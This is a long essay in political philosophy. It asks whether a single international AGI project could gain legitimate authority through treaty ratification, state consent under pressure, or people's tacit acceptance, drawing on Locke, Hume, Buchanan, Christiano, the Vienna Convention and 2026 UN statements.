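The general's signature on the treaty does not bind his subjects. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, which discusses bodies such as the World Trade Organization, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue that a government with no right to rule its own people cannot confer such a right on anyone else, because there is "no legitimacy to transfer". Similarly, a kidnapper cannot give valid consent to medical treatment for his hostage. The general may owe it to other governments to keep his word, and his country may be safer inside the treaty than outside it, but neither fact gives his subjects a duty to obey the project.

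All nine founders are democracies, so this problem would come up only as the project grew. Forethought would invite every other country, including China, to buy equity, whether or not it is democratic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions* reports the reply that almost all states are somewhat responsive to their people, and that no other institution is likely to do better soon. This is a good reason to let undemocratic states take part in negotiations, since they may be the only representatives their people have, but it doesn't show that those people have authorised them.

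The parliament that voted 301 to 299 is in a much stronger position, even though only a minority of adults may have voted for the parties behind the treaty. If 65% of adults voted at the last election and those parties won 46% of the vote, about 30% of adults voted for them, many of whom were thinking about taxes or hospitals. Democracies make all their laws this way, and it would be odd to reject the method only for treaties. Locke accepted it too. In section 140 of the *Second Treatise*, he writes that nobody may tax a man without his own consent, and then equates that consent with the consent of the majority, given directly or through representatives.

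The better objection is that 301 votes are too few for a decision of this size. Many countries require more than a bare majority to change their constitutions, and Locke let communities set a higher threshold if they did so expressly. A majority of two seems fair for a tax that the next parliament can repeal, but it is much harder to accept for a transfer of power that later parliaments might be unable to undo.

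A referendum gives the best evidence of a people's agreement, because the voters answer a question about the treaty itself. The 40% who voted no still didn't agree. If the result binds them, it is because they belong to a community that decides by majority, and a country is more plausibly such a community than humanity is. (Whether its citizens ever agreed to belong is a question for the theory of tacit consent.) But voters in one country can't consent for people in another. If all nine founders held referendums and every voter said yes, about 91% of the world's people would still not have been asked.

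Ratification is also only one of several steps between a voter and the project. A German voter elects members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, who elect a chancellor, whose government would appoint a governor to the project's board. The eight smaller founders would average 1.9% of the equity each, so the governor would cast about one vote in fifty on instructions to the company whose engineers would train the AI. Buchanan and Keohane argue that even within one country the public's influence on officials can become merely nominal, and that international bodies add more steps. The German voter's influence on the board's ordinary decisions would be weaker still, because the US could outvote all the other members together.

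### Buchanan and Christiano on state consent

The philosopher Allen Buchanan has made the best-known case against basing international authority on the consent of states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that such consent is neither sufficient nor necessary. It is not sufficient because states are often the worst violators of human rights, and it is not necessary because international law already binds states to some rules, most clearly the prohibitions on genocide and slavery, whether or not they have accepted them. Buchanan regards those obligations as legitimate if they are compatible with a minimal standard of justice.

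Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argue that requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. They also answer the defence that it would at least protect weak states from strong ones, arguing that weak states usually have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than inside them. They do presume that a global institution is illegitimate if it lacks the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. But they don't think this consent is enough, partly because democratic governments answer to their own citizens and may neglect everyone else. They also require an institution to avoid persistent serious injustice, do better than the available alternatives and keep to its own rules.

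Thomas Christiano, another political philosopher, gives state consent a larger role. In *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (2015), he observes that states are still by far the most important means by which large populations hold power to account. No world body has anything comparable, so for now people can have a say in international rules only through their states. Unlike good conduct, consent to a treaty also gives a state duties to the other parties that do not depend on the merits of each rule.

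Christiano accepts many of the complaints about state consent and turns them into conditions. The states must be highly representative of their people. Experts may do technical work if it serves the aims the states have set. The parties must negotiate fairly, as equals, which rules out some kinds of pressure short of force. When a treaty serves an aim that every state has a duty to pursue, such as international security or the prevention of environmental catastrophe, a state may stay out only if it can give an explanation that falls within reasonable disagreement.

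Neither Buchanan nor Christiano thinks that ratification alone gives an institution a right to rule. They differ on what consent contributes once the other conditions hold. Buchanan sees it mainly as a safeguard against abuse, while Christiano sees it as the usual source of the duty to comply. Samantha Besson takes a position between them. In *Law Beyond the State*, she agrees with the critics that consent doesn't make international law legitimate, but she gives consent a democratic role.

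Even if Christiano is right, his argument should not satisfy a follower of Locke. Álvarez, in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, describes Christiano's model as combining consent twice, first from individuals into states and then from states into international bodies. At the first stage, however, Christiano thinks a state's legitimacy comes from democracy, not from each person's consent. A project that met all his conditions could therefore claim democratic authority, but it couldn't claim that each person it ruled had agreed.

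The draft treaty would also fit Christiano's theory badly. He opposes majority rule among states because it could force unsuitable laws on a society that had voted against them. If China and Vietnam pooled their votes, for example, the Chinese majority would always prevail. Voting by equity has the same defect and also does not count people equally. New Zealand could answer that it accepted the voting rule when it ratified, but whether that answer succeeds depends on how much a government may sign away in advance.

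Christiano's reason for letting states refuse a treaty is that nobody knows the best way to solve global problems, so it helps if groups of states can try different arrangements. A monopoly on AGI would end that experimentation. A state that preferred regulated competition would have a reasonable explanation for staying out. It could also cite a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the proposal, where the author reports growing more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

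Buchanan and Keohane's standard may be too easy for a single AGI project to meet. They set it for bodies that perform only a few governmental functions and do not try to monopolise force, and they say that the stronger notion of authority philosophers apply to states would be too demanding for such bodies. A project able to disarm every army in the world would be more like a state than like the World Trade Organization, so it should meet the stricter standard.

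### Making laws and making legislators

A homeowner who hires an agent to manage her house expects the agent to choose plumbers and collect rent. If the agent retires and gives the keys to a stranger, the stranger has no authority over the house, even if he is a better manager, because only the owner can choose a new agent.

Locke makes the same argument about parliaments in section 141. It has three steps:

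1. A legislature has only the power that the people gave it.
2. They gave it power "only to make Laws, and not to make Legislators".
3. So it cannot hand its lawmaking power to anyone else, and only the people can decide who should have it.

On this view, a government can speak for its people and still exceed its mandate. If a parliament forbids training runs above 10^27 operations, it makes a law, even when it does so to comply with a treaty. Citizens can find out what the limit is and vote for a party that would change it. But if the parliament commits the country to whatever limits a board may choose later, it exceeds its mandate by giving the board the power to make law.

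Forethought's draft asks states to ratify both specific rules and terms that are still open. A parliament can read and debate the 10^27 limit before ratifying. But the draft lets the project change the limit later, and such a change is not among the listed major decisions. The US could therefore apparently lower the limit on its own, bringing much smaller laboratories in all the other member countries under the project's control. Members also promise to abide by the project's other agreements, which are not yet written.

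Locke argues in the chapter *Of the Dissolution of Government* that a prince or legislature which delivers the people into subjection to a foreign power dissolves the government, because people formed a society in order to live under their own laws. By this argument, a parliament that put its country under the command of a foreign board would give the board no authority and lose its own.

Taken literally, section 141 would forbid parliaments from letting medicines agencies decide which drugs are safe or letting central banks set interest rates, yet few people think these arrangements make modern government illegitimate. Locke's defenders can reply that a parliament that can overrule or abolish an agency has only lent it power. This seems right, and whether the parliament can take the power back is a more useful test than Locke's own wording. A medicines agency has no means of resisting a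 law that abolishes it, but a project with superintelligence might.

Locke lets the people do what their legislature cannot, so a referendum could supply the missing mandate, but only a limited one. In section 135 he argues that nobody can transfer more power than he has, and that nobody has arbitrary power even over his own life. Voters could put a project in charge of AI research under published laws, but they couldn't subject themselves to whatever its board might want. Locke adds in section 137 that a person is worse off facing one man who commands 100,000 others than facing 100,000 separate men, because nothing guarantees that the commander's will is better than anyone else's. A board that commanded most of the world's military power would be a much more extreme case.

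### The German court's limits

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) set out a modern version of these limits when it ruled on the Treaty of Lisbon, which reorganised the European Union. Members of parliament and private citizens had complained that the treaty would take so much power from the Bundestag that their right to elect it would lose its value. The court upheld the treaty but barred Germany from completing ratification until parliament passed a stronger law securing its say over later changes to the Union's powers.

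The judges reasoned that the right to vote protects more than the act of casting a ballot. If the body that people elect no longer decides anything important, they have lost most of what the vote was for. From this and from other parts of the German constitution the court derived several limits on what the government and parliament may hand over:

- They may not let an international body decide the extent of its own powers, which German lawyers call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*.
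- They may not give a blanket authorisation. The treaty must set out a programme precise enough for parliament to take responsibility for it, and parliament must approve later changes to the treaty's text.
- The transfer must in principle be revocable, and the other members may not prevent Germany from leaving.
- They may not give up Germany's sovereignty by joining a federal state. That step requires "the directly declared will of the German people alone".

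The court also held that some subjects are especially sensitive for a democracy, among them criminal law, the budget and the use of force by the police and army. The Bundestag must approve each deployment of German troops abroad, and no treaty can move that decision to the European Union.

Germany is one of the nine founders Forethought proposes, so the limits would apply directly to its ratification. The draft treaty is hard to reconcile with at least two of them. The project could change the threshold that determines which research it controls, which comes close to letting it decide the extent of its own powers. The promise to abide by the project's other agreements looks like a blanket authorisation. Germany would also have trouble showing that it could leave, since the draft is an interim arrangement with no withdrawal clause.

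In the Lisbon case, the court could repair a similar weakness through German law by requiring the Bundestag to approve certain changes before Germany's representative agreed to them. This protected German voters because those changes needed the agreement of every member state. Under the draft treaty, members with two-thirds of the vote share can amend the treaty itself. Germany's governor would have only about 2% of the votes, so the Bundestag could instruct the governor to vote against an amendment and Germany could still be bound by it. The court wanted the member states to remain "the masters of the Treaties", but under Intelsat for AGI one state would have that role, alone or with the help of a few others.

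The ruling has no force outside Germany, and many lawyers dislike it. In *The Ruling of the German Constitutional Court on the Treaty of Lisbon*, Tomuschat (2009) accuses the judges of ignoring judicial self-restraint and relying on a theory they had established themselves. That may be a fair criticism of the judges' conduct, but it does less to undermine their reasoning, which would apply equally to a voter in Canada or Japan. Such a voter authorises her representatives to govern for a few years and then answer to her, and it is hard to see how that could include authority to appoint a permanent ruler.

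A defender of the draft could reply that it appoints no ruler. On paper it sets up a joint company, restricts one kind of computing, and includes a promise not to use AI to violate any member's sovereignty. It leaves German schools, courts and taxes alone. Read this way, it resembles an arms control treaty. An ordinary democratic mandate could cover it if it had a fixed threshold, a right to leave, and a requirement that each parliament approve amendments. Citizens of the ratifying countries would then have a good democratic reason to respect the ban on large training runs.

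That mandate would not extend to the power to dominate the world, which Forethought thinks the first AGI project might acquire, because a parliament would have approved only a research ban and a share in a company. Similarly, the governments that joined the original Intelsat agreed to share a satellite network. If the network had somehow given its managers the means to disarm every member's army, those agreements would not have given the managers the right to do so.

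## Countries that stay out or join under pressure

Uruguay is not among the proposed founders of Intelsat for AGI. If it never joined, the organisation's ban on large training runs would not bind it. Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) provides that a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that is not a party to it without that state's consent. Under article 35, such a state takes on an obligation only if the treaty's parties intend this and the state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. The United Nations lists 119 parties to the convention, including every proposed founder except the US. The US signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law, which develops from what states regularly do because they believe the law requires it.

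This rule is awkward for a single AGI project, whose monopoly depends on a ban that covers everyone. The convention does leave the project some claims against outsiders. Under article 36, a non-member that uses a right given to it by a treaty must keep to the conditions attached. If Uruguay took a share of the project's profits on condition that it trained no large models, it could not train them for as long as it took the money. But it could give up the profits and start training without breaking a promise. Article 38 allows a treaty's rule to bind outsiders by becoming customary law, but this normally takes years of consistent practice, and a state that objects from the start can usually stay exempt.

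The project could also appeal to duties that every state has whether or not it joins. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters killed 44 British sailors, and the International Court of Justice later held Albania responsible for failing to warn their ships. The court reasoned that a state may not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Uruguay would breach this duty if it knowingly sheltered a laboratory whose AI systems attacked foreign hospitals. But it could meet the duty by regulating its laboratories well. The duty also applies to the project's members, so it doesn't give them the right to be the only developers.

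### What the draft treaty offers outsiders

Forethought divides non-members into countries that are in good standing and countries that are not. A country is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above 10^27 operations without the project's permission, and has not committed cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return it receives:

- a fraction of the profits
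- the chance to buy access to models the project has opened to outsiders, and to trade for new products that AI develops
- a fair share of newly valuable resources
- a commitment that AI will not be used to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people on its own soil

Every other country loses these benefits and all AI-related trade.

Forethought presents the arrangement partly as fairness and partly as a way to discourage desperate acts by outsiders. In its note on world government, it argues that countries afraid of being ruled by the project might steal model weights, cut corners on safety or bomb data centres. Large benefits and credible reassurances would give them less reason to do so.

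The terms are nonetheless hard on countries that cooperate without joining. Only members may buy frontier chips, and the draft's example is Nvidia's H100 or better. Universities outside the project would therefore lose the right to buy hardware that was launched in 2022 and that many universities already own. Members also decide, by two-thirds of the vote share, who is in good standing, and the draft provides no hearing or appeal.

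### Telling an offer from a threat

A baker makes his neighbour an offer when he asks her to pay for bread, and threatens her when he says he will break her window unless she buys a loaf. In both cases she would be worse off refusing than agreeing, so that comparison can't separate offers from threats. The difference depends on whether refusing would leave her worse off than she was entitled to be anyway. She was entitled to an unbroken window but not to free bread.

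The benefits of good standing look quite different when Uruguay applies this test to each of them.

| Benefit | What Uruguay is entitled to without the treaty | What withholding it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profits | Nothing, unless as compensation for giving up its own research | Mostly the loss of an offer |
| Access to the project's models | Probably nothing | The loss of an offer |
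| Trade in AI-made products | Whatever members have promised in trade agreements | A threat where it breaks those promises |
| Share of new resources | Free access to outer space, which no state may claim | A threat, for resources in space |
| Respect for its sovereignty | All of it | A threat |

The last row is the most serious. The UN Charter already forbids states to threaten or use force against any other state's territory or independence. A promise to respect Uruguay's sovereignty if it stays in good standing therefore makes conditional something Uruguay is already entitled to. Forethought may not have intended this condition, since the promise covers "any country's national sovereignty", but the draft lists it among the benefits that countries in bad standing do not receive. Moving the promise to a clause that applies to every country would remove the threat without weakening the ban.

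The law on trade is less clear. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that an American embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the general rule against interfering in another state's affairs, although it did breach a commercial treaty between the two countries. No state has a general right to trade with another. But Uruguay and all nine founders belong to the World Trade Organization, whose members have promised not to discriminate against one another's goods except on limited grounds, including essential security. The founders would probably invoke the security exception, which seems more convincing for advanced chips than for AI-designed medicines.

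### Treaties signed under pressure

On 15 March 1939, President Emil Hácha of Czechoslovakia signed his country over to German protection in Berlin after Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Modern law would treat his signature as invalid. Under article 51 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, consent obtained by coercing a state's representative has no legal effect, and under article 52 a treaty is void if it was procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter.

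Poorer countries wanted the convention to go further. At the conference that adopted it, nineteen states, most of them African or Asian, proposed that "force" should include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that this would make too many treaties uncertain, since almost any state that regretted a treaty could say it had agreed because it was short of money. The conference settled on a separate declaration, annexed to its Final Act, which condemns military, political and economic coercion but does not void treaties obtained that way.

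Forethought's proposal lists both hard bargaining and threats that might invalidate a country's consent. Most of its "sticks" are aimed at the US, which might otherwise build AGI alone. The countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment could refuse to supply it, or supply China instead. Others could ban their citizens from working on American projects or close their markets to American AI. The US has no general right to Dutch lithography machines, so a refusal to sell them would be hard bargaining unless it broke a contract. But Forethought adds that some countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war. If one of those threats persuaded the US to sign, its signature might be void, and an American president who wanted to leave the project would have a good legal argument that the country had never joined.

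The main reason Forethought gives for the other countries to join is that if the US built AGI by itself, they would have little share in its control or benefits, and at worst would risk "total disempowerment". Fear of this can push countries to join even if no one threatens them.

### Uruguay's choice

Uruguay has about 3.4 million people and an economy of roughly $80 billion a year. As a cooperative outsider, it would receive about 0.028% of the project's equity if all 193 UN members were in good standing. If the project made $1 trillion in profit in a year, Uruguay's share would be around $280 million, or a little over $80 a person. To get a board seat, it would have to provide more than 1% of the investment. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so 1% of that run alone would cost Uruguay $10 billion, an eighth of its annual output. A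 smaller investment would give it some votes but no seat. If it refused both membership and good standing, it would lose access to AI-related trade.

Suppose Uruguay joins to avoid the cut-off. Its consent is probably legally valid, because nobody used or threatened force. Under the stricter moral test, Uruguay must have had a reasonable alternative, and whether it did depends on how much trade counts as AI-related. A country that can't buy advanced chips or use the best models is poorer than it might have been, but it can still sell beef and wood pulp and govern itself. If AI came to run most of the world's farms, factories and ports, though, the same treaty terms would amount to an almost complete embargo. Uruguay's agreement would then show very little beyond its wish not to starve. The option of staying out in good standing helps, because Uruguay could keep its trade without joining,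 but it would still have to accept the research ban, which is the part of the project's authority that needed its consent.

Defenders of the project could reply that small countries often sign treaties out of need. Few could prosper outside the World Trade Organization, yet people generally accept that its rules bind them. A patient who will die without surgery also has no good alternative, yet she can consent to it.

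That reply is sound when the other party did not create the need. The surgeon did not cause the patient's tumour, but if he had poisoned her and then offered the antidote in exchange for her house, her signature would give him no right to it. For Uruguay, the danger of disempowerment comes largely from the AGI race in which the project's leading member is competing, and the danger of an embargo comes entirely from the treaty. Locke extended the point to people who exploit a need they did not create. In section 42 of his *First Treatise*, he argues that a rich man who withholds relief from a starving person in order to make him a vassal has no more right to that person's obedience than a robber with a dagger.

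Joining may still be Uruguay's wisest move, and its government would be right to bargain for the best terms it could get. A state that prudently decides to join under pressure can be obliged to keep some of its promises, especially to other small members that relied on them. But the decision is much weaker evidence that Uruguayans have accepted the project's authority over them.

### Precedents for binding the unwilling

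Article 2(6) of the UN Charter requires the United Nations to ensure that non-members act in accordance with its principles "so far as may be necessary" to maintain international peace. This duty falls on the organisation, so the article does not by itself show that an organisation may rule outsiders. When the Security Council imposed sanctions on the white minority government of Rhodesia in 1966, Switzerland, which did not join the UN until 2002, denied that the sanctions bound it and limited its trade with Rhodesia by its own decision. The best defence of article 2(6) is that states must not attack one another whether or not they are members. That defence supports an AGI project that enforces a duty outsiders already have, such as not launching an AI-directed attack, but not one that invents a duty to stay out of AI research and then enforces it.

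Article 108 of the UN Charter is a better precedent for overriding dissent. An amendment to the Charter binds all members once two-thirds of them have voted for it and ratified it, including the Security Council's five permanent members. With 193 members, the other 64 could be bound by a change they had rejected. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so the Charter's rule needs its own justification. The justification is that each state accepted article 108 when it joined, much as Locke's citizens accept majority rule by joining a community. The Charter's drafters also recorded that a member unable to accept an amendment could leave. The article therefore supports binding members of an AGI project who lose a vote, but it gives the members no power over a country that never joined.

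The same reasoning points to what may be the project's best legal route to a worldwide ban. Under article 25 of the UN Charter, members have agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and the Council has used this power to make general rules. In 2004 it required every state to adopt laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. If the Council decided that unlicensed AGI research threatened international peace, it could order all 193 members to stop it, including those that voted no or had no vote. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that France has already argued that AI can fall within the Council's remit because it makes knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain. Such an order would need nine of fifteen votes and no veto. It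 would also rest on an agreement to let the Council keep the peace, which is a doubtful basis for giving one organisation a permanent monopoly on the world's most valuable technology.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 most resembles Forethought's draft. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, while the other parties promise not to acquire them and in return gain access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. After India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, the Security Council condemned the tests and urged both countries to join the treaty "without delay and without conditions". Urging them to join would have made no sense if the treaty had already bound them.

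Nuclear suppliers did, however, restrict trade with countries that refused inspections. After India's first test in 1974, exporting states formed a group to coordinate their rules, and from 1992 they generally sold nuclear equipment only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries that opened all their nuclear sites to inspectors. This is a good precedent for letting a project's members refuse to sell advanced chips to a country that won't let anyone check how it uses them. It is a much weaker precedent for cutting off all AI-related trade, because India could still sell textiles and software abroad while suppliers withheld reactors. It also suggests that exclusion would fall harder on small countries. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India, a market of more than a billion people, but a country as small as Uruguay could not count on similar treatment.

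### What governments said in September 2026

Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. None of the main positions comes close to agreement to a single AGI project.

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, is the most promising text for the project's defenders. It asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Its 22 signatories come from 20 countries, since two of them lead Finland and one heads the European Commission. The 20 include Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, which are four of Forethought's nine founding countries. The Hague Insider's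 *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes that the US and China are not among the signatories.

President Trump told the Assembly the next day that the US "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which he called super intelligence. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Xinhua, 2026) also quotes him as promising to encourage the technology and "not rein it in". He was rejecting outside control, and would probably also reject a treaty under which other founders could block American decisions. He was not rejecting American dominance, since *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech* (Revell, 2026) reports that he said he would ensure the US wins superintelligence. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted every region to develop its own computing power and language models,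 which is close to the opposite of a monopoly.

The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed constraining AI with a new global governance structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and warned against cliques that force others to take sides. A coalition that closed its markets to countries in bad standing could face that complaint. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) reports that Russia's deputy representative wanted each state to decide its own controls and any talks to proceed by consensus. Even the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who asked the Council for safeguards, wanted the world to keep AI's power from concentrating in one company or country.

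Many of these speakers could have bound their countries if they had meant to. Under article 7 of the Vienna Convention, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can perform every act needed to conclude a treaty without showing special authorisation. Public statements can sometimes bind a country too. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to announcements by its president and ministers that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but the court found that France had intended to be bound by a specific promise. Agreeing to explore an institution commits a government at most to looking into it, and the institution in the Finnish text would check other people's AI, not build its own.

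The same gap appears in a later statement, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, published on 9 November 2026. It affirms a "common responsibility" for building advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all". A monopoly might try to achieve this by selling access to everyone, but governments that endorse the aim could also pursue it through many competing developers. Their endorsement therefore doesn't give one project permission to forbid the others.

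## Tacit acceptance by residence, use and silence

Even if no vote or treaty authorized the project, billions of people would still live under its rules. Most would go on working and raising children, many would use its AI, and few would try to stop it. Its defenders could argue that these people had accepted its authority by their conduct. People often agree to things without saying so. For example, a woman who gets into a taxi and names a street owes the fare, although she never said she would pay it.

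### Locke's traveller on the highway

Locke needed tacit consent because very few people ever expressly agree to obey their government. In section 119 of the *Second Treatise*, he asks what should count as a sign of it, and his answer takes in almost everyone. It makes no difference whether a man owns an estate, rents a room for a week or is "barely travelling freely on the highway". With some help from section 120, the argument runs:

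1. The founders of a commonwealth put their land under its government, so the land comes with a condition: whoever uses it must obey the laws.
2. A person who uses the land accepts the condition.
3. Therefore everyone within the territory has agreed to obey.

Locke limits this result in two ways. Under section 121, the duty ends when the use ends. A landowner who has never expressly consented may give up his land and join another commonwealth, or help to found a new one on any land he finds "free and unpossessed". Under section 122, a person who lives quietly under a country's laws doesn't become a member of it by doing so, and is more like a guest who follows the rules of the house.

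A single AGI project would have trouble relying on Locke's opening premise, because no landowners ever put their land under its control. His reasoning has some force for the computing equipment and models the project would own, since a company that rents space in its data centre accepts the limits that come with it. But a researcher in Nairobi who trains a model on her own chips uses nothing that belongs to the project. Member states might claim to lend the project their territory, but that would cover only their own residents, and only if the states had the authority to lend it.

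### What silence means at a meeting

Simmons explains when silence counts as consent with the example of a board meeting. The chairman proposes to hold the next meeting on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks. The members have agreed to the change as fully as if each had said yes, because they meet three requirements, which Simmons divides into five:

- They know that the chairman is asking for their agreement and will take silence to mean yes.
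- They have a reasonable time to object and an accepted way of doing it, and they know when the time is up.
- Objecting is easy and will not cost them anything terrible.

A member who had fallen asleep would not have agreed to anything by staying silent. In Simmons's example, silence would not have counted as agreement either if the chairman had told objectors to cut off an arm.

Simmons concludes that ordinary residence fails this test. No official asks people on their eighteenth birthday whether they accept the government, so a woman who stays in her home town isn't answering that question. Locke's traveller may well have a duty to obey traffic laws, since he could kill somebody by ignoring them, but that duty wouldn't depend on his consent.

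Silence also leaves no record of who has consented. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computerised draw. The next day none of them can prove the appointment, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them authority. He thinks both consent and authorisation must be public, partly so that other people can tell whether anyone has withdrawn them. In a boardroom, everyone can see who was present and said nothing, but a project that claimed the tacit consent of eight billion people could not show which of them had heard the question.

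### Hume's ship

David Hume's *Of the Original Contract* (1748) gives two replies to the argument from residence. One is that people can consent only to what they think is up to them. Most people born under a government believe they owe it allegiance by birth, so Hume finds it absurd to infer that they chose to give it.

Hume's reply has force even against a new project, though nobody alive was born believing that they owed it obedience. Many people think advanced AI is coming whatever they do, which puts them in much the same position as the subjects Hume describes. Someone who gets on with her life because she thinks she can't affect the outcome hasn't accepted it. Children born under an established project would fit Hume's description even better.

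Hume also replies that a poor peasant or artisan who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to emigrate. He compares such a person to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying on board, because he "must leap into the ocean, and perish" if he leaves.

The comparison is too harsh for people who can readily move abroad. The United Nations counted about 304 million people living outside their country of birth in 2024. A Dutch nurse can move to any of the other 26 European Union countries with few formalities, so if she stays, that is some evidence that she finds the Netherlands acceptable. Hume himself says that the truest tacit consent comes from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws.

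A project with worldwide reach would take away everyone's option to leave. Savings and language lessons might help the peasant move to another country, but no country would be outside a worldwide research ban, so neither the Dutch nurse nor a billionaire could escape it. Nobody could be Hume's informed foreigner, because nobody would arrive from outside. Locke's unpossessed land would not help either, because the ban would apply even in Marie Byrd Land, a part of Antarctica that no state claims.

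Defenders could answer, correctly, that nobody today can escape states altogether, which is one reason to doubt that residence shows consent to any state. But people who can choose between countries can at least compare them. A government that treats its people badly may also lose its doctors and engineers, a pressure that a worldwide project would not face.

### Beran's territory for dissenters

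The philosopher Harry Beran tried to save the argument from residence in his 1987 book on consent theory. He argues that adults who stay in a state and accept membership of it do agree to obey it, provided that they have real ways out. The state must let people emigrate and let regions secede, and there should also be a "dissenters' territory" for people who do not want to belong to any state.

The proposal is demanding but coherent for an ordinary state. Dissenters who move to the territory escape the laws they object to, and everyone who stays has turned down an alternative.

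An AGI project that set aside such a territory would have to decide whether people there could train advanced AI. If it allowed them to, serious rivals would move their engineers and data centres there, and the project would lose its monopoly. If it didn't, people who moved there would still live under the same rule they had objected to.

The territory would also need to be large, since even 1% of humanity is 82 million people. Nearly all the land that could support that many people already has residents, and they would have to agree to the arrangement too.

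Hume saw two other difficulties long before Beran wrote. He observed that when emigrants settle an uninhabited region, their old prince still claims them as subjects. He also observed that a prince who saw his people leaving in large numbers would sensibly stop them, to avoid emptying his kingdom. A project able to disarm every army could take the territory back at any time, so the dissenters would be independent only for as long as the project allowed it. The project would have a strong motive to take the territory back if leading AI researchers began to move there.

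A more modest version might work if the project promised to leave alone any community that wanted to live without its AI, somewhat as the United States lets the Amish take their children out of school after the eighth grade. This would make using the project's AI more of a choice. But the research ban would still cover these communities, so living outside them could not count as agreement to the ban.

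The project could instead ask for objections and treat silence as consent, as the chairman does in Simmons's example. It could announce its rules in every language, allow a year for replies and promise that nobody would suffer for objecting. This is probably the most promising way to seek tacit consent, because people could object without having to move away. However, about a quarter of the world's people do not use the internet, and many others would never hear of the announcement or would not believe the promise.

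The project could not exempt objectors from its authority without ending its monopoly, so people would soon realise that objecting changed nothing. Their silence would then show only that they saw no point in objecting.

### Four possible signs of acceptance

Without such an invitation, defenders would have to infer consent from what people already do. None of the four likely candidates is sure to meet all of Simmons's requirements.

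| Sign | Do people know they are agreeing to be ruled? | Do they have a time and a way to refuse? | Could they bear the cost of refusing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living under the project's rules | No | No | No, because there is nowhere else to go |
| Using its AI | Rarely | Yes, they can decline the terms | Often at first, but less as they come to depend on it |
| Accepting a share of its profits | Only if the payment clearly comes with that condition | Yes, if they have to apply | Usually, unless they are very poor |
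| Not resisting | No | No | Often not |

Living under the rules fails as a sign of consent for the reasons Simmons and Hume give. The other three signs are more complicated, because in each case people could in principle act differently.

### Using the project's AI

As of December 2026, more than a billion people use AI. Even if they all used the same project's systems, and using them counted as consent to its rule, most of the world's people would not have consented.

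When a user clicks a button to accept the terms of service, she and the company both understand the click as agreement. She agrees to rules for using a product, so the company may close her account if she breaks a rule against designing weapons. The project could add a sentence saying that she also accepts its authority over all AI research, but few users would notice it. On 1 April 2010, the British retailer Gamestation added a clause to its online terms that gave the company its customers' immortal souls. Customers could easily opt out by ticking a box, and those who did got a £5 voucher. About 7,500 customers left the box unticked because they did not know there was anything to object to.

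Lazar argues that better notices would not solve the problem, and gives two reasons to doubt that consent to terms and conditions can justify a company's power. The first is that other people bear part of the burden. When a user shares her data, companies can infer things about people who never agreed to share theirs, and she has no authority to accept that for them. Similarly, a subscriber in Toronto who freely accepted the research ban could not accept it for the researcher in Nairobi.

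Lazar's other reason is that consent needs a reasonable alternative. People can give up digital services entirely, but he thinks this takes too great a personal sacrifice to count as a reasonable alternative. With AI, the strength of the objection depends on the person. A retired carpenter may lose very little by never using a chatbot, while a translator might lose her job. Today a dissatisfied user can also switch to a rival company, but a single project's monopoly would remove that option.

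In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) extend the objection to public services. Locke's account assumes that people can leave, but they argue that people lose this right of exit when they cannot take part in society without AI. Their examples include automated tax filing, digital identity checks and welfare payments decided by an algorithm. They conclude that under these conditions, neither living in a place nor using a service is enough to bind anyone.

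Chung and Schiff suggest replacing consent with safeguards. For example, citizens might have a set period to review and challenge major changes to an AI tax system before the government introduced them. This would give people the time and means to object that Simmons requires. But a citizen whose challenge failed would still have to use the system, so Chung and Schiff are right to offer the safeguard as a substitute for consent rather than a form of it.

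### Taking a share of the profits

Suppose the project paid $80 a year into every adult's bank account. Its defenders could say that people who take the money owe something in return. They might appeal to the principle of fair play, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out in 1955 and John Rawls later developed. It holds that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme ought to do their part when others do theirs. The duty comes from fairness to the other participants, so it could support the project's authority even without consent.

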